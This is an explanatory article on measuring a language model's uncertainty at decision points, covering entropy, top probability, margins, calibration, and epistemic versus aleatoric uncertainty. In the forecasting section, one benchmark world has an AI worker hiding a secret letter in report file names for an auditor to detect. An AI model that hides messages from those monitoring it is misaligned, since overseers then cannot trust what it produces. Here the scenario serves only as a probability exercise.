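# Entropy, top probability and margin as evidence about a language model's decisions

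## Logits, probabilities and three measures of uncertainty

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that the model reads or writes as one unit. Before each new token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more. Together, these probabilities are the output distribution. Software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

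Most of these steps produce something of little interest, such as a comma or the second half of a long word. At a few of them, the next token determines which option the model takes, such as answer B or C, yes or no, or a refusal or a reply. Researchers call such a point the decision position, and they treat the distribution there as evidence of how confident the model is. They usually reduce the distribution to one number: the largest probability, the gap between the two leading options, or the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. All three take little extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities. However, they can conflict, and none of them is by definition the chance that the answer is right.

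### From text to probabilities

Current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer adds two updates to it. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part transforms what is already at the position. After the last layer the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logit. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the whole final step is

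$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

where $h_L$ is the vector after the last layer, LN the normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. A logit therefore has meaning only relative to the other logits. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the logit of the token that opens a tool call in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. The logit averaged 32.28 on prompts where that token always ranked first, and still averaged 25.11 on prompts where some other token always ranked higher.

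Softmax preserves only the differences between logits, which it turns into ratios of probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable.

### Temperature

Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature, $T$. The software divides every logit by $T$ before applying softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the same result follows from the probabilities alone, so nobody needs the logits to apply it:

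$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the distribution is unchanged. As $T$ falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the leading token, and as $T$ grows, the distribution approaches uniform. The ranking of the tokens never changes, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

Entropy rises with temperature at any single step. The proof is short. Write $\beta = 1/T$ and let $H$ be the entropy. Then

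$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where the variance is that of the logits under the tempered distribution. A variance cannot be negative, so entropy can only fall, or stay level if all the logits are equal, as $\beta$ goes up and the temperature comes down.

The guarantee does not extend to whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro give a toy model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is again nearly a coin flip (0.51 to 0.49), but after a 0 it is almost certain (0.99 to 0.01). Lowering the temperature makes a first token of 1 more likely, so the second token is more often uncertain. When the temperature drops from 1/3 to 1/10, the entropy of the two-token text rises from 1.06 to 1.08 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The effect is small and the case is constructed, but it refutes the claim that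 a higher temperature always means more varied text.

### What counts as a decision

The easiest case is a multiple-choice question. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, told models to reply with a letter and a full stop, searched the reply for the first such letter, and recorded the probability the model assigned to that token.

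Yes-or-no judgements need a little more care, because a model can express the same answer through several tokens. In a study of moral judgement, Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, summed the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", summed those of the four opposite tokens, and compared the totals. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to a medical decision with two permitted answers, HIGH and LOW risk, collecting variants in capitalisation and spacing. If $S_k$ is the set of tokens that express option $k$, the recipe is

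$$q_k = \sum_{i \in S_k} p_i, \qquad P_k = \frac{q_k}{\sum_m q_m}$$

The second step rescales the totals for the permitted options so that they add up to one. This discards any probability the model gave to tokens that don't express any of these options.

Training can also make refusal a one-token decision. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) puts a special token at the start of every training response, one for refusals and another for ordinary replies. The probability of the refusal token serves as a confidence score, and the operator chooses how high it must be before the model refuses. Ordinary models have no such token, but the probabilities for their first token still help predict the type of reply. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, collected about 3,000 chats and trained a simple classifier on the first token's log-probabilities alone. It distinguished refusals, greetings, replies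 to thanks and substantive answers with an accuracy between 0.974 and 0.998, depending on the model. The two lowest figures came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, commercial models whose interfaces returned only the 20 most probable tokens.

Calling a tool, such as a web search or a code interpreter, is a decision of the same form. Qwen3 models open every tool call with one reserved token, so Gong and colleagues could read the choice between calling a tool and answering directly from whether that token was the most probable first token. In coding prompts they had selected for this effect, replacing "write" with "discuss" flipped the choice. The average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutrally worded requests and 0.004 for requests to analyse or discuss. When several tools are available, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses the margin between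 the first tokens of the two best candidates to warn of a wrong call.

### The measures and their formulas

Sort the options by probability, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the largest and $p_{(2)}$ the runner-up, with logits $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$. The measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Most certain | Least certain, with $K$ options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-one probability | $p_{(1)}$ | 1 | $1/K$ |
| Probability margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 1 | 0 |
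| Logit margin | $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ | no upper limit | 0 |
| Entropy | $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ | 0 | $\log K$ |

The two margins are versions of one idea on different scales. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the shared denominator:

$$\frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(2)}} = \frac{e^{z_{(1)}}}{e^{z_{(2)}}} = e^{\,z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} = \log\frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(2)}}$$

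The logit margin is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so anyone who can see the log-probabilities can compute it by subtraction. Rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to one doesn't change the margin, because both probabilities change by the same factor. When an option covers several tokens, the corresponding quantity is $\log q_1 - \log q_2$, the log of the ratio of the summed probabilities.

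The logit scale is useful when probabilities are extreme. If a model's probabilities for two options move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.999 and 0.001, the probability margin grows by only 0.018, while the logit margin grows by 2.3. Shi chose the log scale because the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59 percent of the benchmark examples, so an intervention could shift the model's preference substantially while barely changing the probabilities. Raw logits can also reveal a change that doesn't alter the final choice. At 200 points in simulated customer-service conversations, Gong and colleagues removed a direction that promotes tool calls from Qwen3-8B's internal state. The logit of the call token fell by 5.55 on average, yet only 36.7 percent of the calls disappeared.

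Entropy uses the whole distribution. The surprisal of option $i$ is $-\log p_i$, which is larger for less probable options, and entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by each option's probability. Exponentiating the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would produce it, so an entropy of $\log 3$, about 1.10 nats, corresponds to three equally likely options. In *LogitScope*, Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026) ran a small model over the preamble of the American Declaration of Independence. Average entropy per token was 1.70, and it rose to 6.33 when they reversed the word order.

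Calculating entropy over the full vocabulary requires the probability of every token. When an interface returns only the top $K$ tokens, researchers rescale those $K$ probabilities to add up to one and calculate their entropy. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, then divide this entropy by $\log K$ and subtract the result from one to get a confidence score between 0 and 1.

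### Four options and two

Distribution A assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 to four answer letters, and distribution B assigns them 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16.

| | A | B | More certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-one probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| Probability margin | 0.02 | 0.33 | B |
| Logit margin | 0.04 | 1.08 | B |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.79 | 1.24 | A |

In A, the model gives almost no probability to two letters and splits the rest nearly evenly between the other two. In B, one letter is clearly the most probable, but none of the others has a negligible probability. Entropy is lower for A because two options are nearly eliminated. Its 0.79 nats correspond to about 2.2 equally likely answers, against 3.5 for B. The margins depend on how close the runner-up is to the leader, while top-one probability depends only on the leader. Which of these matters more depends on what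 the reader wants to predict.

Temperature never reorders the options within a distribution, but it can change how distributions rank against each other by top-one probability or entropy. The tie between A and B in top-one probability breaks in favour of B at $T = 0.5$, where A has 0.52 and B has 0.75. At $T = 2$ A leads, with 0.44 to 0.37. At $T = 0.25$ entropy falls to 0.69 for A and 0.19 for B, which reverses their original ranking. The ranking by logit margin stays the same because temperature divides every margin by the same number.

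With exactly two options the disagreement vanishes. Let $x$ be the larger probability, so that the other is $1 - x$ and $x$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Each measure is then a function of $x$ alone, as the curves in the appendix of *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) illustrate for top-one probability, probability margin and entropy. The probability margin is $2x - 1$ and the logit margin is $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, both of which rise with $x$. Entropy is $-x\log x - (1-x)\log(1-x)$, and its slope, $\log\frac{1-x}{x}$, is negative everywhere above 0.5. Any two cases therefore come out in the same order of confidence by every measure:

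| $x$ | Probability margin | Logit margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 | 0.06 |

The measures are equivalent only if the probabilities of the two answers add up to one. Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.30 on one question, and "yes" 0.55 and "no" 0.05 on another, with the remainder going to unrelated tokens. The top-one probability is higher on the first question, but the margin is larger on the second. Rescaling the probabilities of the two permitted answers to add up to one gives "yes" 0.67 on the first question and 0.92 on the second, so both measures are then higher on the second.

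### Calibration and ranking

A score of 0.8 invites the reading "right four times in five". Calibration is the property that makes this reading correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Formally, if $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

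$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p$$

No finite sample has enough cases at every exact value of $p$, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin $B_m$, the share of correct answers with the average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

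A calibration error of zero is perfect, although the value depends on how the analyst draws the bins. A low error also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps identify its mistakes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

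Picking out mistakes is a matter of ranking, and the usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

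An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance level, which is the score of the model that always reports 0.7. Plaut and colleagues imagine a model with the opposite failing, whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Suppose it answers ten questions and gets six right. Every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the answers at 0.8 are never right, and the ECE is $0.6 \times |1 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0 - 0.8| = 0.38$, which is very poor. A user who knew to set a threshold at 0.85 could catch every error with these scores, but taking them at face value would mean trusting answers that are always wrong.

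AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives temperature scaling as an example. This is correct for two-option forecasts but may not hold with more options, because changing the temperature can change how cases rank by top-one probability, as A and B show.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROCs for real confidence signals cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions, well short of 1. In its simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the correct answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.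 They also point out that the standard metrics don't separate epistemic uncertainty, which better knowledge could remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains when several answers are valid.

### Where the measures come from

All three measures predate current language models and come from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, wanted to sort news headlines by topic without labelling hundreds of thousands of them. Their program trained a classifier on a few labelled headlines, had a person label the four whose estimated probability of belonging to the topic was closest to 0.5, then retrained and repeated. This "uncertainty sampling" cut the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by up to 500-fold. The rule is unambiguous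 with two classes, but researchers generalised it to more classes in three ways: choose the example with the lowest top-one probability, the smallest margin or the highest entropy. Lewis and Gale acknowledged that relying on a single classifier tends to understate the true uncertainty.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) did much to extend the use of uncertainty measures from choosing examples to catching errors. It tested how well the largest softmax probability of an ordinary trained classifier separated right predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87 on three standard image datasets, falling as the task got harder, and 0.82 on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The paper also tested the distribution's divergence from a uniform one, which equals $\log K$ minus the entropy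 for $K$ classes, and found closely similar results.

Their paper also shows that the top probability can be high when the prediction is wrong or the input is meaningless. On those image datasets, the top probability of wrong predictions averaged 86, 80 and 66 percent. When a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, its top probability averaged 91 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. They conclude that the top probability can mislead when "viewed in isolation". It becomes informative when compared with the values the same classifier produces on cases it gets right.

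Eight years later, Plaut and colleagues repeated the test on 14 chat models and five multiple-choice datasets and found a similar split. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, indistinguishable from zero). But the more accurate models were better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones by top probability. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, and AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29 percent of the questions correctly, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87 percent correctly.

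## What the output distribution can and cannot establish

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question and its output distribution gives B a probability of 0.70, with 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 for the other letters. A reader could take the 0.70 as support for four different claims:

| Claim | What it says here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frequency | The model would pick B in about 70 of 100 runs | None, for a one-token choice sampled at temperature 1 without truncation |
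| Stability | The model would probably still pick B if the prompt changed slightly | Trials with changed prompts |
| Correctness | In cases like this one, the model is right about 70 percent of the time | Many similar cases with known answers |
| Knowledge | The model lacks some information that would settle the answer | A standard for what there is to know |

The claim about sampling follows from how the software picks tokens. For a one-token answer at temperature 1, 100 independent runs would produce B about 70 times, give or take 5. Other settings change how often the model picks B. At temperature 0.5, it picks B 91 percent of the time. Many services also truncate the distribution, for example by keeping only the most probable tokens that together reach 0.9. At temperature 1, this would leave only B and the runner-up, raising B's share to 78 percent. If the model reasons in writing before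 it answers, the 0.70 holds only for the reasoning it has just written, and another run could produce a different distribution.

The output distribution describes the model's response to one exact prompt, so a high probability doesn't establish that a decision will survive rewording. In the coding prompts that Gong and colleagues selected, changing one verb flipped the model's decision about whether to call a tool, even though its original decision had a high probability.

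How well the output distribution indicates correctness depends on calibration, and a model can be calibrated without knowing much. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a predictor that ignores the preceding text and always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, yet is fully calibrated.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers who want to measure knowledge usually start from the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates it with a learner that watches tosses of a fair coin. As the tosses accumulate, the learner comes to know that the coin is fair but still can't predict the next toss, so its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero while its aleatoric uncertainty rises to the maximum.

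Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, apply the distinction to language models. Their examples are two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one right answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas. They group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one option. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over these options and $p^{\ast}$ the true one. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two terms:

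$$-\sum_i p^{\ast}_i \log p_i = \underbrace{-\sum_i p^{\ast}_i \log p^{\ast}_i}_{H(p^{\ast}),\ \text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p^{\ast}_i \log \frac{p^{\ast}_i}{p_i}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p^{\ast}\,\Vert\, p),\ \text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term depends only on the true distribution, so improving the model cannot reduce it. The epistemic term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two are identical.

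### When there is one right answer

If only one answer, $y^{\ast}$, is right, the true distribution puts all its probability on it. The aleatoric term is then zero and the epistemic term is $-\log p(y^{\ast})$, so a model that gives the right answer a low probability has high epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems about this case.

High entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. If the model's entropy is at least $\delta$, its probabilities are spread out and no option can exceed some ceiling $\alpha$. The ceiling is the value at which one option has probability $\alpha$, the others share the rest equally, and the entropy is exactly $\delta$:

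$$-\alpha \log \alpha - (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{K-1} = \delta$$

With four options and an entropy of at least 1 nat, no option can have a probability above about 0.67. The right answer is one of the options, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\log 0.67$, or 0.40 nats. This bound holds for each individual question, whatever the model and whichever option is right.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a distribution can have the same low entropy whether its leading option is right or wrong. If entropy is at most 0.325 nats, the leading option has a probability of at least 0.90. Epistemic uncertainty is then at most 0.11 nats if that option is right, but at least 2.30 nats if it is wrong, because the right answer has a probability of at most 0.10.

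What limits the number of confident mistakes is the model's average loss $\bar{L}$, the mean of $-\log p(y^{\ast})$ over many questions. Each such mistake adds at least 2.30 to the total, so a model with a low average cannot make many. If $\gamma$ is the lowest value the top probability can take at entropy $\delta$ or below (0.90 in the example), then

$$\Pr\big(\text{leading option is right} \mid H(p) \le \delta\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\log(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H(p)\le\delta)}$$

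If the average loss is 0.2 and the model is this confident on 80 percent of questions, at least 89 percent of its confident answers are right. If the average loss is 1.0 and the model is this confident on 40 percent of questions, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Computing the average loss requires questions with known answers, so even in this favourable case the guarantee depends on evidence from outside the distribution.

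### Why the distribution cannot separate the two sources

When a question may have several valid answers, both guarantees fail. High entropy may mean that the model has learned none of the valid answers, or that it has learned all of them and spreads its probability over them. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation on the model's distribution can distinguish these two cases.

The proof takes two lines. Fix any distribution $p$ over $K$ options. The truth might be exactly $p$, and then

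$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\, p) = 0$$

Or the truth might lie entirely on the option that the model considers least likely, with probability $p_{\min}$, and then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{\ast}\,\Vert\, p) = -\log p_{\min} \ge \log K$$

The inequality holds because $K$ probabilities that add up to one can't all be larger than $1/K$. Entropy, top-one probability, margin and every other function of $p$ have the same value in both cases because $p$ is the same. For distribution A of the previous section (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01), the epistemic uncertainty could be zero or 4.6 nats.

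This result shows only what can happen, so entropy may still be a useful guide across questions of a particular kind. Tomov and colleagues make this point too, explaining that the problem arises because we don't know how ambiguous a question is. If we knew that every option was equally valid, entropy would be informative again, but low entropy would then mean that the model had wrongly ruled out valid answers.

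### Tests on questions with several answers

To test the argument, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known true distribution over answers. They took two existing sets of questions with several answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and reworded each question to ask for one answer. They then estimated the true distribution by counting how often passages of English Wikipedia state each answer, using a language model to check that each passage contains the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

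For each question they drew 30 answers from a model, grouped them by meaning, and computed the divergence between the true distribution and the model's. They compared this with several uncertainty scores on six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Their measure is the chance that, of two questions, the score ranks as more uncertain the one where the divergence is larger. It reads like an AUROC. TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with one accepted answer each, served as the comparison. The ranges cover the six models:

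| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over meanings | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The scores are close to useless on MAQA*. They fail less badly on AmbigQA*, where the result depends on the test. When Tomov and colleagues tested only whether entropy could separate questions with a divergence above $\log 2$ from the rest, the AUROC for Gemma 3 12B was 0.93 on TriviaQA, 0.75 on AmbigQA* and 0.56 on MAQA*. They attribute the higher figure on AmbigQA* than on MAQA* to the many AmbigQA* questions on which one answer dominates.

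Performance fell steadily as the true entropy rose, and on the most ambiguous questions several scores ranked cases in the wrong order, as the theory predicts. The problem was worse in larger models. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the figure for entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Small models often haven't learned any of the valid answers and scatter their guesses, so their high entropy reflects missing knowledge, whereas a large model's high entropy more often reflects the variety of valid answers.

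The weak point of these experiments is their standard of truth, which treats the frequency of an answer in Wikipedia as the probability a perfect model should give it. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions and similar results, so the choice of collection matters little. But Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that language models approach such frequencies even with unlimited data. The definition can also assign high epistemic uncertainty to a model whose answers are all right. A model that answers the fire-triangle question with "oxygen" 98 percent of the time, and with each of the other two right answers 1 percent of the time, has an epistemic uncertainty of about 2.2 nats. A model that gives a probability of 0.11 to the only right answer to a question has the same uncertainty.

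### Scoring by whether the answer is right

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoid the problem by accepting any valid answer as correct. They had GPT-5 rewrite multi-answer questions in three ways, and people checked the results. The first version has a single right answer. The second asks for any one of several right answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail needed to answer, so the right response is to ask what the user means. There are 539 questions of each type.

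They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models using the prediction–rejection ratio. It measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a user discards the most uncertain ones, on a scale where 0 is random discarding and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages over the five models:

| Score | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
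|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores got worse, but they kept much of their value. The scores based on token probabilities lost roughly 30 percent of their performance when several answers were valid. The near-collapse that Tomov and colleagues observed on MAQA* therefore depends partly on what they used the scores to predict. Entropy provides little evidence about whether a model's distribution matches the frequencies in an encyclopedia, but it still provides some evidence about whether the model's answer is wrong.

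Goloburda and colleagues also found that multiple correct answers and vague questions push the scores in opposite directions. If a question has $N$ equally good answers, a model that has learned all of them gives each a probability of $1/N$, so the surprisal of a correct answer is $\log N$. For four answers that is 1.39 nats, which can be mistaken for uncertainty about what is correct. When questions were vague, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered it, with lower measured uncertainty than on questions they got wrong.

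A model can be confident on an ambiguous question because it has learned only one of the valid answers. For this reason, *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) proposes treating ambiguity as a property of the question and the model together. In its experiments, the larger, more capable models recognised more of the valid answers, so learning more can raise a model's entropy on such questions.

A model's activations might reveal how ambiguous a question is even if the output distribution doesn't. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested how well different signals from Llama 3.1 8B identify the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. Entropy over meanings had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, while a simple classifier on a middle layer's activations reached 0.73.

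Staliūnaitė and colleagues then gave a predicted probability of ambiguity to a system that estimates whether an answer is wrong. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the prediction–rejection ratio of entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. Their example is the question of how many levels Pac-Man has, for which 256 and 21 are both defensible answers. The estimated chance of an error was 74 percent with entropy alone and near zero with the ambiguity signal added. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because they tuned their systems on the same questions they report results for on these two datasets. They also estimate that about 16 percent of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, so even this benchmark, usually treated as unambiguous, has some of the same problem.

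### Coins, dice and simulated worlds

Some requests have a known correct distribution of responses. A model that simulates a fair coin, for example, should say "heads" half the time. Toney-Wails and Wails (*Certain but not Probable?*, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten such requests, including rolling a die, drawing a card and picking a Shakespeare play. They ran each request five times unchanged and five times with an explicit instruction such as "fair" or "uniformly at random".

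Every response was a valid outcome, but none of the distributions was correct. Both models said "heads" in all ten coin tosses and "4" in all ten rolls of the die. GPT-4.1 gave its die result an average probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die. The correct probability is 0.17. With the fair die, its entropy was 0.31 nats, when it should have been 1.79. Asking for randomness sometimes made the distribution less accurate. When the prompt asked for a card uniformly at random, the DeepSeek model's average probability for the card it drew rose from 0.6 to 0.994, and the card was always the seven of hearts.

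The numbers for the longer lists are rough, since the interfaces returned only the 20 most probable tokens and many answers take more than one token. The coin result is clearer, with 0.999 on heads and 0.001 on tails. Entropy is almost zero, while the divergence from a fair coin is about 2.8 nats. The low entropy doesn't show that the model knows the coin's odds, because a model that gave the correct odds would have high entropy. The claim about sampling frequency does hold, since the model says "heads" almost every time.

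Both models could state the correct probabilities in conversation, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that they don't understand coins. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, documented the same gap by counting answers over repeated runs. They asked models to reply "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied "1" in 2 of 100 runs. All eight models they tested nearly always chose whichever answer was supposed to be more likely, and raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference.

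In a more realistic task, Yang and Zhang gave five models a description of a fragment of genetic material that could belong to either of two genes. Based on the evidence, the models should have chosen gene A 40 percent of the time. All five worked out this figure in their reasoning but then almost never chose A. A model can thus work out the right distribution and still not produce it. Measuring epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between $p^{\ast}$ and $p$ includes this failure.

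Forecasts of real events are harder to check because each case has only one outcome. Whether or not a company defaults, the result doesn't reveal whether the chance of default was 10 or 30 percent. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating three worlds: the acceptance of scientific papers, the leaking of a secret by an AI worker, and corporate default. A program draws the hidden facts of each case, determines the outcome from them, and writes a memo that discloses only some of them. The true probability of the event is then the share of the possible combinations of facts matching the memo that lead to it, with each combination weighted by how likely it is.

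The leaking world is simple enough to work through. The worker's report has a file name with 16 letters, and half the time the worker hides a secret letter at a position that depends on the type of report. The other letters are random. The auditor knows that the secret is one of $m$ letters, and sees that the letter at the relevant position is among them. If the worker hid the secret, the probability of that particular letter is 1/26. If not, the secret must fall within the range ($m/26$) and the letter must appear by chance (1/26). Hence

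$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{memo}) = \frac{1/26}{1/26 + (m/26)(1/26)} = \frac{26}{26+m}$$

The answer is 0.87 with a range of four letters and 0.76 with a range of eight. Greater intelligence cannot improve these figures without more information. Even a perfect forecaster would misjudge 10.8 percent of the companies in the default world at the middle of three disclosure levels.

Dai and colleagues compared 16 models at that middle level, after showing each of them 25 memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence from the true probabilities in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two. In a follow-up, they varied the number of examples. On peer review, Jev, a model built to return probabilities, improved from a divergence of 0.248 nats with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model, got worse,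 going from 0.199 to 0.411.

With 50 examples, Luna had a worse divergence than a forecaster that ignored the memos and always reported the overall acceptance rate of 24.1 percent. That forecaster would be perfectly calibrated, and its divergence, calculated from the benchmark's published entropies, would be about 0.36. In these results, the models reported their probabilities either as a written number or through an interface designed for the purpose. These reported probabilities may differ from the token probabilities behind a plain yes or no.

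### Other definitions of epistemic uncertainty

Tomov and colleagues' argument depends on defining epistemic uncertainty as the divergence from a true distribution, and other definitions exist. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) use the same definition for single tokens, splitting cross-entropy into the true distribution's entropy and this divergence, but they note that researchers have not agreed on any framework for models that generate text. They also discuss an alternative that swaps the two distributions in the cross-entropy, so that the entropy term is the model's own entropy.

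The main alternative is Bayesian. It replaces the single model with a whole range of models that fit the training data, each with its own parameters $\theta$, and asks how much they disagree. In the notation of *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), with question $X$, answer $Y$ and training data $\mathcal{D}_n$, epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information

$$I(Y;\theta \mid X,\mathcal{D}_n) = H(Y\mid X,\mathcal{D}_n) - H(Y\mid \theta,X,\mathcal{D}_n)$$

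The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two models both assign 50 percent to yes on a yes-or-no question, the averaged prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the epistemic part is zero. If one model assigns 100 percent to yes and the other 100 percent to no, the average is still 50 percent, but each separate prediction has zero entropy, so the epistemic part is 0.69 nats.

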